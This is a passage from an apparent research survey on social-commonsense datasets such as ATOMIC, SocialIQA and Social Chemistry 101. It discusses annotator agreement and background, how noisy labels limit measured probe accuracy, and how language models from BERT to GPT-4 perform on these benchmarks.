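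ATOMIC attributes the actions of institutions to individuals. One event in Hugging Face's copy is "PersonX abolishes ___ in the states", which would normally take a legislature or a court. Workers described PersonX as bold, heroic and authoritative. These descriptions leave out votes, offices and legal powers, though they may be fair guesses about a famous reformer.

The graphs barely cover non-human actors. ATOMIC's only variables are people, though Sap and colleagues suggest adding others, such as cities. In ATOMIC 2020, CapableOf also covers animals and storms. Desires covers beings that can want things, but Hwang and colleagues point out that it describes what they want in general, not in a particular situation. A researcher could read "PersonX" as an AI agent, but the workers who wrote the labels were picturing a human.

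SocialIQA's longer contexts can describe a mistaken belief or an organization. But its questions still come from ATOMIC's nine relations, so none of them is directly about what someone believes.

### A compliment, sincere or not

In ATOMIC's entry for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", PersonX wanted to be nice and feels good, and PersonY feels flattered, smiles and wants to return the compliment. Crowdworkers described PersonX as "caring" and "flattering".

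Suppose PersonY is a manager and PersonX praises her latest report so that she will approve an expense claim without checking the receipts. The table shows what a graph would need in order to represent this.

| What the graph would need | In the manipulative case | Where ATOMIC could put it |
|---|---|---|
| PersonX's aim | to get the claim approved unchecked | xIntent, as free text |
| PersonY's feeling | flattered | oReact, the same as before |
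| PersonX's real opinion | the report is poor | nowhere |
| PersonX's theory of how praise works | a flattered manager checks less carefully | nowhere |
| What PersonY thinks the aim is | to be nice | nowhere |
| What PersonX wants PersonY to think | that the praise is sincere | xIntent, but not linked to the real aim |
| The link to the later request | the praise prepares the ground for it | nowhere; isBefore in ATOMIC 2020 gives only the order |

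ATOMIC labels the intent behind a compliment as "to be nice", which is also what a manipulator giving one wants PersonY to believe. The label is probably right for most compliments. But a probe that predicts it may have learned how a compliment looks to a trusting observer, and the reaction labels can't correct this because PersonY feels flattered whether or not the compliment is sincere.

The third row isn't essential. PersonX might sincerely admire the report and still mention it only to get the claim through. The hidden aim and its intended effect on PersonY's judgment make the compliment manipulative, so a label for insincere praise would miss some cases.

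Other resources do name flattery. ConceptNet classifies it as a type of compliment and lists "insincere", "excessive" and "contrived" among the related terms. A video-labeling scheme from NIST (2023), the US standards agency, has separate labels for "compliments", "flatters", "lies to" and "manipulates". A probe could use these as targets, but annotators have to infer the hidden aim before they can apply "manipulates", and the label doesn't record their reasoning.

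A better dataset would need pairs of stories in which PersonX says the same words for different reasons, with a label for each row of the table. Kwon's birdhouse messages used this kind of design, but their sender had nothing to hide.

### Deception, coercion and threats in the data

In a warning reproduced in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning*, Sap and colleagues say they deliberately kept violent and problematic events in ATOMIC because the consequences of such events are also part of common sense. They removed only a small set of badly outdated events. The card doesn't give the number of events that involve deception, coercion or threats.

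Searching the 24,313 events for verbs such as "lie", "trick", "force" and "threaten" would give a first estimate of how many involve deception or coercion. Someone would need to read the results, because the search could also return events that use these verbs in other senses, such as "PersonX lies on the couch" or one in which it threatens to rain.

The search would also miss deception that appears only in the answers. In Hugging Face's copy of ATOMIC 2020, for example, the event "PersonX acts as PersonY agent" has effects that include "collects a commission", "pretends" and "lies". Its intents include "to make money", and PersonX is seen as "kind" and "thoughtful". Perhaps one worker imagined a loyal agent and another an impostor. The graph lists all of these answers under the same event, so readers can't tell whether the person who lies is also the one who seems kind. A careful count would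 therefore need to cover both events and answers, and report them separately.

In the original files, "none" means that a worker actively gave an empty answer, while an empty list means that the worker didn't annotate that relation. Treating both as "no effect on others" would make harmful acts look harmless.

### Who the people are

The placeholders PersonX and PersonY remove relationships as well as names. *COKE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "PersonX misses calls from PersonY". PersonX may worry about work if PersonY is an employer, or feel loved if PersonY is a girlfriend, but ATOMIC has one entry for both cases.

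The placeholders also make it hard to check how the graph portrays particular groups. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence on how commonsense resources portray groups, but it covers ConceptNet and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from websites, and not ATOMIC.

Mehrabi and colleagues chose 329 words for groups of people, defined by origin, gender, religion or profession. They gathered over 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that mentioned these groups, and turned the triples into sentences. They then masked the group names and ran two classifiers, one for sentiment (emotional tone) and one for regard (whether a sentence portrays a group positively or negatively).

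In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative by sentiment and 3.4% by regard, compared with 36.5% and 38.6% in GenericsKB. The shares differed widely between groups. The highest share of statements with negative regard for any group was 17% in ConceptNet and 100% in GenericsKB. Some groups had thousands of statements and others had none.

These percentages are rough. When Mehrabi and colleagues compared the classifiers with human ratings of ConceptNet statements, people agreed with only 34% of the regard classifier's "prejudice" labels and 53% of the sentiment classifier's. The sentiment classifier also missed about three-quarters of the statements that people considered prejudiced. However accurate the classifiers are, ConceptNet does contain triples such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest).

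COMeT, a model trained on ConceptNet to generate new triples, also produced prejudiced output, such as (muslim, Causes, terrorism). Retraining it only on neutral triples raised the share of its output that people rated neutral from 55.8% to 60.5%, but lowered the quality score of its triples from 55.8 to 49.9.

None of this carries over directly to ATOMIC, whose events mostly don't name a group. Its workers may well have pictured PersonX as someone of a particular gender or culture, but a search for group names wouldn't reveal it. ATOMIC 2020 is more closely tied to ConceptNet, because Hwang and colleagues imported about 172,000 triples from it. However, they left out RelatedTo, the relation in the lawyer example, and had workers check three other relations for invalid triples and prejudiced descriptions of people. Mehrabi and colleagues' percentages therefore don't describe ATOMIC 2020 either.

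### Later collections: thoughts, roles and sanctions

COKE, the graph from Wu and colleagues, adds the thought that comes between a situation and a feeling. Each of its 45,369 chains runs from a situation through a clue to a thought, and then to an action and an emotion. For example, someone due to give a talk at a university tomorrow (situation) has plenty of experience (clue) and expects to impress the audience (thought), so they sleep well (action) and feel joyful (emotion). In another chain, the speaker fears messing up and practices in front of a mirror.

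To build COKE, Wu and colleagues picked 400 ATOMIC events and had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite them as specific situations, then draft the rest of each chain. Eight graduate students in social psychology selected and revised the drafts, keeping about 70%. The finished graph has only 1,200 situations, on five everyday topics, and its six emotions don't include guilt, shame or pride.

COKE could represent the manager's side of the compliment example, in which she thinks PersonX admires her work, feels joyful and approves the claim. But each chain follows one person's thinking, and no label shows that a thought is false or that someone else deliberately caused it.

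*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) records how norms depend on the setting and the people in it. It asked workers when a behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected in a given setting. Drinking coffee is normal for a customer in a café, for example, but not for the barista on duty or for a child in a classroom. The dataset's 155,000 norms have an average of 2.6 conditions each, covering roles, personal attributes, other behavior and surroundings.

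Conditions in NormBank can also interact. A waiter is allowed to drink soda, and people are usually allowed to drink it while working, but a waiter is not allowed to drink it while working. A probe for rule-breaking would have to combine the role with the activity to judge this correctly, so NormBank is a harder test than a general rule of thumb about soda.

NormBank comes closer to covering institutions than ATOMIC does, since it includes banks, hospitals and the roles within them, though its labels still apply to what individuals do there. These labels have a serious weakness for probing, because "unexpected" covers both forbidden or taboo behavior and behavior that is merely very unlikely. Ziems and colleagues also found that other workers judged only about half of a sample of NormBank's entries fully correct. They trace some disagreements to background knowledge, such as whether a worker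 knew of a Cambodian New Year custom of honoring one's ancestors. All the workers were English speakers in the United States in 2022.

Neither collection records what happens after someone breaks a norm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built *NormReact*, described in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, by asking 871 people about 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101. Respondents judged how the person responsible and any observers would feel, and what observers would do and should do, with options from doing nothing to gossip, confrontation or telling an authority. The answers depended heavily on the relationship. "Do nothing" made up 22% of responses for family and close friends, 38% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers.

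Such labels would let a researcher probe a model's predictions about punishment separately from its judgment of the act. But they record the raters' expectations, not the rule-breaker's. If someone hides an act because they expect their friends to be angry, *NormReact* has no label for that expectation.

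## Re-annotation studies: whose judgments the labels hold and how far people agree

A few crowd workers decided each label in SocialIQA and Social Chemistry 101, and for most rules of thumb only one did. Other workers might have decided differently. Researchers can check this by re-annotation, giving the same items to new people and comparing the answers. The new raters usually accept the official labels, but they disagree often enough to affect how readers should interpret a probe's score.

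Several of these studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement among the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and a negative value means that the raters agree less than expected by chance.

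### SocialIQA's official answers

For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected ratings of the three answers to each of 125 questions from SocialIQA's development set. Five people rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question, so the raters couldn't compare the options. The official answer did not get the highest average rating in 28 of the questions (22.4%).

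One of these questions is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the official answer. All three seem reasonable, and "relieved" would have tied with "proud" if the one person who rated it 2 had rated it 5. Some of the 28 mismatches may therefore come from the new ratings and not from SocialIQA. But when Palta and colleagues read the 28 questions, they found a prominent problem in nearly all of them. Most often the question was ambiguous or an answer didn't fit it.

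Alpha for these ratings was 0.46, so the raters disagreed a little over half as much as they would by chance. Palta and colleagues also showed people all three answers together and asked for the best one. Alpha rose to 0.66, though the two tasks use different scales, and the majority's choice matched the official answer in over 87% of cases. The official answers therefore reflect fairly well which of the three answers people choose when they see them together, but reflect less well which one people find most plausible when they see each answer alone.

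The least plausible answer to each SocialIQA question had an average rating of 2.12, slightly above "technically possible", and the second-best averaged 2.88, close to "plausible". So a probe that separates the right answers from the wrong ones is mostly separating likely reactions from less likely ones.

Palta and colleagues also gave the questions to nine language models. GPT-4 matched the official answer on 53.8% of the problem questions and 89.9% of the rest, compared with 71.2% and 94.4% for people. The models' scores on the problem questions ranged from 38.5% to 73.1%. The model percentages fit totals of 26 problem questions and 89 others, presumably because ten of the 125 questions served as worked examples in the prompts. With 26 problem questions, each one changes a model's score by almost four percentage points.

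A model that always picked the answer people rated most plausible would, by definition, get every problem question wrong, so it would score about 77% on the 115 questions. GPT-4 scored 81.7%. To score above 77%, a model must predict which answer SocialIQA's own workers preferred. This might involve real social insight, since people who see all the options also tend to prefer the official answer, but it could also come from learning how the workers wrote correct answers.

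Ying, Collins and colleagues found lower agreement in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025). They drew 30 items from each of nine tests and recruited 117 people to rate every answer option on a slider from 0 to 100. The participants' responses matched the official answer 72% of the time on a test of moral permissibility and 68% of the time on SocialIQA, where guessing would give 33%. Sap and colleagues had reported 84% to 87% for people on SocialIQA. The sliders may explain part of the difference, because they don't force people to compare the options and choose one.

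Sliders can also record information that a forced choice discards. One of the nine tests classifies remarks as supportive or unsupportive, and it labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive". Participants rated the remark's supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread. Ying and colleagues also asked how confident people were in each rating, because a 50 could come from someone sure that the remark is mildly supportive or from someone who has no idea. They recommend that tests of subjective judgments keep the whole distribution of answers.

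### Who shares Social Chemistry's judgments

The SocialIQA re-annotations reveal little about other cultures. All of Palta and colleagues' raters, for instance, lived in the United States. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked beyond the United States to study annotator position, meaning the background and outlook of the people whose judgments became the labels. They put 300 items from Social Chemistry 101 on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In return for rating how acceptable the actions were, volunteers could see how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's. In total, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings.

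Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings for each item and correlated the averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the group's average ratings and the labels, and 0 means no linear relationship. They tested GPT-4 the same way. Raters in the table are grouped by the region where they had lived longest. The second column gives each group's average number of ratings per item across the 300 items.

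| Region | Ratings per item | Alpha within the group | Correlation with original labels | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 27.6 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
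| Orthodox Europe | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The very large difference in group size would alone produce a gap between Latin Americans and Americans or Australians, so the gap doesn't by itself show that Latin Americans share far fewer of these judgments. Averaging 28 ratings cancels out most of the individual quirks that remain in a single rating.

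A standard formula from psychological testing gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If ρ is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has this reliability:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Correlations shrink with the square root of the reliability, R. If we take the English-speaking group's alpha of 0.51 as ρ, R is about 0.97 with 28 ratings per item and 0.51 with one. With only one rating per item, the English-speaking group's correlation with the labels would have been around 0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97), or 0.55. That is about the same as the African-Islamic figure and not far above the Latin American one.

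Small samples can't explain the whole pattern, though. The Confucian group had fewer than two ratings per item and still reached 0.75. In a comparison by native language, which has much more data, native English speakers' ratings correlated with the labels at 0.76. Other people's ratings, about seven per item, correlated at 0.62. By the same formula, the smaller sample should have lowered the correlation only to about 0.73. The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences in judgment, or difficulty with the English wording.

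The Latin American figure deserves particular caution because it was not statistically significant after Santy and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. When they grouped people by current residence, the figure rose to 0.54 and was significant.

Santy and colleagues also chose items that were likely to divide people, using signs such as Social Chemistry's own estimates of controversy. For example, men on average rated "telling a woman what to do" close to OK, while women rated it as bad. Christians rated going to church to practice one's religion as good, while Buddhists and people with no religion rated it as OK. Choosing such items was sensible for finding differences between groups, but the correlations probably understate agreement on the dataset as a whole, since most people would agree much more easily about something like hurting a partner.

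GPT-4's answers correlated more strongly with some groups' judgments than the original labels did. For Muslim participants, the correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for the labels, and the gap was similar for Orthodox Europe. This may only mean that one worker's label is noisier than the model's answer. Either way, when GPT-4 disagrees with a Social Chemistry label, its answer may still be closer to what many people think, and scoring against the label alone would count it as a mistake. Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments, had a correlation of 0.61 with the English-speaking group, lower than GPT-4's. Its highest correlation was with the Baltic group, at 0.72.

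### Predicting what other people think

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, analyzed Social Chemistry's estimates of how many people agree with a rule, using the 400 rules that had 50 raters each. The raters came from a pool of 100 US residents, 83 of whom were White.

Alpha for these estimates was −0.032, so the raters agreed no better than chance. This is far below the 0.51 for English speakers who judged actions in *NLPositionality*. The two studies asked for different things, and estimating public opinion may well be harder than saying whether an act is rude. Lopsided ratings can also lower alpha, as they do kappa. Still, a researcher should hesitate before training a probe on one worker's estimate of how many people agree.

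Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to 11 language models. They numbered the five agreement bands from 0 (under 1%) to 4 (over 90%) and measured the distance between a model's answer and the band that raters chose most often. For example, a model that picks "over 90%" where raters most often picked "about 50%" is two bands away. Snowflake's Arctic and the largest Llama 3.1 model did best, averaging about half a band away when the prompt included a table explaining each band.

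The prompt mattered a great deal. The smallest Llama model was about 0.8 bands away with a plain prompt, but about 2.5 with a short description after each option. With the plain prompt, it also refused to answer for 20 of the 400 rules, and Galarnyk and colleagues counted each refusal as the maximum distance of 4. Refusals therefore account for 0.2 of the 0.8 bands, although they don't measure the model's predictions of people's judgments.

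Nine of the models came closest to raters aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults. The evidence on wealth is weaker, because eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, a group of only 15, and the other three were closest to people earning under $30,000.

In a larger study, *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Whiting and Watts analyzed ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, nearly all of them in the United States. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. The statements came from sources such as news stories, campaign emails and books of aphorisms, and 697 came from ATOMIC.

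A statement counts as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree. If d is the share of people who accept a statement, its consensus score c is 2 × |d − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Its awareness score a is the share who correctly predict the majority view. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is √(c × a). For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so c is 0.73, a is 0.95 and the overall score is 0.83.

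Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Opinions and statements about social life scored lower, which is awkward for social graphs. Whiting and Watts also searched for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of statements. Most of these groups contained either few people or few statements, according to *Commonsensicality*, an article from the researchers' own lab, CSSLab. However, each person had rated only about 1% of the statements, so the search relied heavily on a statistical model's predictions of the other ratings.

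Whiting and Watts found that age and gender did not predict a person's commonsensicality, and CSSLab reports little variation by race or political leaning. These results can be consistent with *NLPositionality* because the studies measured different things. Two groups can match the majority equally often while departing from it on different statements. A sample with only ten people from outside the United States also can't show how much countries differ.

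In a later study, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements. When scored as individual survey respondents, 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Many of these models are now several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

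Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then checked whether the statements that were common sense to this population were also common sense to people. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43, and GPT-4o only 0.13. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer to every question, even where people were split. They suspect that post-training causes this, because it rewards a single preferred answer. Such a model may still have learned that people disagree, but its "yes" and "no" probabilities won't show it.

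For comparison, they repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves, and the halves' scores correlated at 0.60. Chance lowered this correlation because each half had only about 11 or 12 ratings per statement. The models were compared with the full sample's scores, which are less noisy, so they could exceed 0.60. By the same kind of correction as before, a perfect model could reach roughly 0.87.

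### Carelessness, disagreement and a narrow pool of raters

A new rater may contradict a label because the original worker clicked the wrong button, because the two people sincerely disagree, or because the original workers all came from a group with unusual views. These causes look the same in a table of mismatches but need different solutions.

| Problem | Evidence that would reveal it | What helps | What doesn't help |
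|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | People change their own answers when someone asks again | Several ratings per item; removing careless raters | Recruiting from more countries |
| Real disagreement | People stick to their answers but differ from one another | Keeping the share of people who gave each answer | Taking a majority vote and discarding the rest |
| A narrow pool of annotators | Another population gives consistently different answers | Recruiting that population | More ratings from the same pool |

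In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured how much raters vary on questions that should be easy. In one test, 244 crowd workers judged whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple" were plausible, with five ratings for each of 2,000 sentences. In another, six researchers and PhD students answered questions about everyday situations such as a camping trip. Their answers were noticeably inconsistent, even though the group was small and careful.

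Some of the variation was what Kejriwal and colleagues call level noise, which arises when some raters say "plausible" more readily than others. Some was pattern noise, where raters differ over particular sentences. Changing whose labels served as the standard changed the estimated accuracy of people by almost 10% in some cases, and ChatGPT's by more than 4%. Calling all of this variation "noise" suggests that there was a right answer and people missed it. That's fair for "He drinks apple", but people may disagree about whether Ash feels proud or relieved without anyone being mistaken.

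Asking the same person twice is the best way to separate carelessness from disagreement. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, did this with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, one of Social Chemistry's sources. Participants judged whether the post's writer was at fault and said how confident they were, then answered both questions again after a short interval. In the control group, which saw nothing about other people's views, participants changed their verdict or became less confident in only 5.3% of judgments.

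Yet the forum's users had split almost evenly over some of these dilemmas, which Chen and colleagues had chosen partly because they were controversial. If individuals rarely change their answers but the crowd is evenly split, most of the split must reflect real disagreement. The test is easy to pass, because people may have remembered what they had said a few minutes earlier. A gap of several weeks would make the result more convincing.

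The judgments also changed more easily than the control group's results suggest. When participants saw what share of forum users disagreed with them, but no arguments, 15.9% of judgments weakened. Among judgments with room for more confidence, the share that strengthened rose from 8.6% to 25.9%. Some labels may therefore depend on what a worker knew about other people's opinions, which annotation guidelines seldom record.

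A narrow pool of annotators is the hardest of these problems to notice from inside a dataset. Social Chemistry's workers were mostly White, college-educated Americans, and more of them were women than men. Santy and colleagues found that the labels best fit people with backgrounds like the workers'. If such workers agree, alpha will be high and every quality check will look reassuring, but the labels may still be wrong about people elsewhere.

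### How noisy labels limit a probe's score

Suppose that a probe decides whether an ATOMIC answer suits an event, and that somebody has built a test set with suitable and unsuitable answers. Suppose also that 13.8% of the test labels are wrong at random. This figure is the share of ATOMIC's answers that Sap and colleagues' judges rejected. If the probe is right with probability a and a label is wrong with probability e, the probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

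measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

This gives a score of about 82.6% (0.95 × 0.862 + 0.05 × 0.138) for a probe that is right 95% of the time, and only 86.2% for a perfect probe.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2% |
| 95% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 71.7% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50.0% |

Noise also brings probes closer together. A real difference of 10 percentage points between two probes shrinks to about 7.2, which is easier to mistake for chance. A researcher who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation:

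a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The calculation assumes that there are two categories, that each item has one right answer, and that label errors are unrelated to the probe's errors. ATOMIC meets none of these conditions exactly. The 13.8% comes from judges who may have been careless or too strict, and it covers only answers that workers had offered as suitable, so the error rate for unsuitable answers is unknown. The calculation therefore illustrates the size of the effect but shouldn't be used to correct the results of any real probe.

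Sincere disagreement limits scores in a similar way. If 70% of people call an act rude and each test label comes from one person at random, no probe can match more than 70% of the labels for that act on average. Cleaning the data won't raise this limit, because none of the labels is a mistake. A better target would be the share of people who call the act rude, and a probe could then get a perfect score by predicting 70%. Measuring that share requires many ratings per item, which Social Chemistry has for only 400 of its rules.

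A shared bias has the opposite effect on the score. Suppose the labels differ from another population's views on 13.8% of items, always of the same kinds, such as those about duties to parents. The probe can learn this pattern, so it might match 100% of the labels but only 86.2% of that population's judgments, and its test score would not show the difference. A probe may therefore score very high because it has learned one group's outlook in detail, while a good probe may score low because its labels are noisy.

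### Is it enough to say whom the labels describe?

Defenders of these datasets have a good reply to much of this criticism. A dataset meant to describe North Americans' judgments is no more defective than a dictionary of American English, as long as its creators state whom it describes, as Forbes and colleagues did. Santy and colleagues also consider specialized datasets very valuable when researchers design them deliberately for a particular culture or community.

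The reply works for modest claims. If researchers say their probe predicts how American crowd workers around 2020 judged everyday acts, low agreement in Latin America doesn't refute them. Demanding that every dataset cover every culture would also be unreasonable, because nobody has the money for that and a worldwide average might not match anyone's judgments.

It works less well for the existing data. The public version of Social Chemistry leaves out the annotators' backgrounds, and Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask its creators for them. Even with this information, most rules have grades from only one person, so a user can't tell whether Americans in general would call an act bad or only that one worker did. "North American" is also broader than the evidence supports, because all the raters whose backgrounds Galarnyk and colleagues obtained lived in the United States.

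Knowing where ATOMIC's and SocialIQA's workers live doesn't settle whom they had in mind. A worker who writes that PersonY feels grateful for the coffee may be imagining a friend, a stereotype or themselves. A similar difficulty arises in the study of common sense by Nguyen and colleagues, who deliberately left "most other people" undefined, so each rater decided whom it meant. Two raters could disagree because one was thinking of their town and the other of the whole country.

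Researchers may also lose track of whose judgments the labels record when they move from the dataset to the probe. A researcher may start with "this worker graded the action as bad", train a classifier on thousands of such grades and then call it a detector of wrongdoing. A note in the original paper about the annotators won't prevent this. The probe's target label has to state the limit, for example "acts that US crowd workers in 2019 and 2020 graded as bad".

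Dataset makers could easily release each person's rating separately, with the rater's background where privacy allows, and collect repeat ratings for a sample of items. Researchers could train a probe on the original labels and score it against each group's judgments. If the probe did well for Americans and much worse for Nigerians, they would know not to use it for Nigeria without new labels. They would need far more than one rating per item from each group, though, to avoid the sampling problem in *NLPositionality*.

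## Question answering and generation: what models' outputs show

The simplest way to test a model's social knowledge is to describe a situation, ask a question and mark the answer. Researchers can do this with any model, including commercial ones whose hidden states they can't see. But a model can answer correctly without inferring what the people in the situation think or feel, and it can fail because of how the researcher asked the question.

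### Clues in SocialIQA's answers

When Sap and colleagues released SocialIQA in 2019, their best model was BERT-large. After training on 33,410 questions, it scored 64.5% on the test questions, while people scored 84.4%. They also tried removing parts of its input on the development questions.

| What BERT-large received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
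| Context and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

BERT-large scored 32.7 percentage points above chance when given the full input, and 12.2 points above chance, over a third as much, when given only the answers. The answers therefore contain clues to which one is correct, and a probe trained on the same answers could also learn them. The model given the full input may have relied on these clues less, because it had better information.

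Some of the clues are stylistic, but others rely on very general social knowledge. For a question about what will happen to Tracy after she gives birth, one wrong answer is "throw her baby at the wall". Anyone could reject this without reading about Tracy, because doing so takes some knowledge of how people behave but no inference about the situation.

BERT-large's mistakes also suggest that it relied on which words usually go together. It predicted that Remy, already checking in, would next want to "arrive at a hotel", and that Alex would feel "ashamed" after winning at arm wrestling. Both answers fit the topic, but the first describes something Remy had already done and the second better fits the person who lost.

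Sap and colleagues estimated from BERT-large's learning curve that it would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80% accuracy on SocialIQA. Other models reached that level much sooner. By 2021, a model trained on SocialIQA had reached 83% on the test questions, almost the same as people.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Training on thousands of SocialIQA questions can teach a model how the dataset's workers write correct answers, as well as how people behave. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of this problem by testing GPT-3 without such training. The prompt included up to 35 solved questions, and the answer GPT-3 gave the highest probability counted as its choice. Its best score was 55%. With no solved questions, it scored 45% on a sample of 400, about the same as BERT-large had scored when given only the answers.

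GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main person in a situation than on questions about anyone else. In one example, Aubrey babysits Tracey's kids for the summer to make extra money. Asked what Tracey will want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which fits Aubrey. The correct answer was to let Aubrey know she is appreciated.

Sap and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 does worse on questions about other people because most text follows one character and says much less about what the others think. That would make other people's reactions (ATOMIC's oReact relation) harder to learn from ordinary text than the main character's (xReact). But they didn't check this against GPT-3's training data, and questions about other people may simply be harder for everyone.

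Results added in March 2023 cover newer models, which had to reply with the letter of the correct answer. Without solved examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.3%. These scores come from 400 questions, so chance alone could easily move GPT-4's score by four points either way. GPT-4 still scored about 7 points lower on questions about other people than on questions about the main character.

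GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the questions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's training data included part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that contains SocialIQA's development questions. Sap and colleagues therefore declined to conclude that GPT-4 was close to human performance. Researchers could check for memorization by swapping Aubrey's and Tracey's roles, since a model that had memorized the original answer would probably get the new version wrong.

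Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so its 79.3% is a poor guide to how a current model would score. A much higher score would be hard to interpret, because some questions are faulty and a model can gain points by predicting which answers SocialIQA's crowdworkers preferred.

A good SocialIQA score also doesn't guarantee other social abilities. The same 2023 update tested GPT-4 on stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another person is out of the room. GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of the questions about where people thought the object was, compared with 50% for guessing. SocialIQA has no question type for beliefs, so it was unlikely to reveal this weakness.

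### Having models complete the graph

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. Hwang and colleagues set a harder task by giving models an event and a relation from ATOMIC 2020 and having them write the missing second item. Crowd workers judged 5,000 of each model's answers and accepted those they thought were at least sometimes true or likely.

Some models received only a prompt, while others, called COMET models, had first been trained on the graph's triples. None of the first items in the test triples had appeared in that training, so COMET models couldn't simply repeat what the graph listed for them.

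| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | Prompt only | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Prompt with five examples | 73.0% |
| COMET, based on GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | Training on the graph | 72.5% |
| COMET, based on BART | 0.4 billion | Training on the graph | 84.5% |

COMET training on the graph nearly doubled GPT2-XL's acceptance rate, making it about as good as a model over 100 times its size. It is less clear what the model learned. Hwang and colleagues point out that a language model may encode knowledge it can't express when prompted, and that COMET training may mainly teach it to express that knowledge.

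The results for HinderedBy, the relation for what could prevent an event, fit this explanation. Workers accepted only 1.3% of GPT2-XL's answers, compared with 85% for the COMET model based on BART. GPT2-XL was trained on millions of web pages, many of which must have mentioned people failing to do what they wanted, so it probably failed to identify which relation the prompt called for.

But COMET models also learn some of the content from the graph. Hwang and colleagues trained a version of BART on the graph alone, and workers accepted 54.9% of its answers. Many events share the same likely answers, so a model can get many right by learning which answers are common. Pretraining on ordinary text raised the acceptance rate by about 30 points. Researchers who want to know what a model learned from ordinary text therefore shouldn't probe a COMET model, because it has already been trained on the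 graph's labels.

The study also shows that marking answers by comparing them with the graph can be misleading. Workers accepted almost the same share of answers from GPT-3 and from the COMET model based on GPT2-XL. But COMET had learned to imitate the graph's wording, so it scored 0.653 on CIDEr, an automatic measure of how closely the wording matches the human answers, while GPT-3 scored only 0.175.

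For "PersonX loses PersonY's wallet", the graph lists "to get the wallet" as what PersonX wants. One COMET model generated "to find the wallet" and the other "to apologize". The apology is at least as sensible as the other two answers, but a metric that compares its words with the graph's answer would score it near zero.

### Adding graph knowledge to a model's input

COMET models learn the graph's contents during training. Bauer and Bansal (2021), in *Identify, Align, and Integrate*, instead looked up relevant statements in ATOMIC or ConceptNet and attached them to each SocialIQA answer, so that BERT received them with the question. They compared this model with a BERT model trained and tested on the same questions without the added statements.

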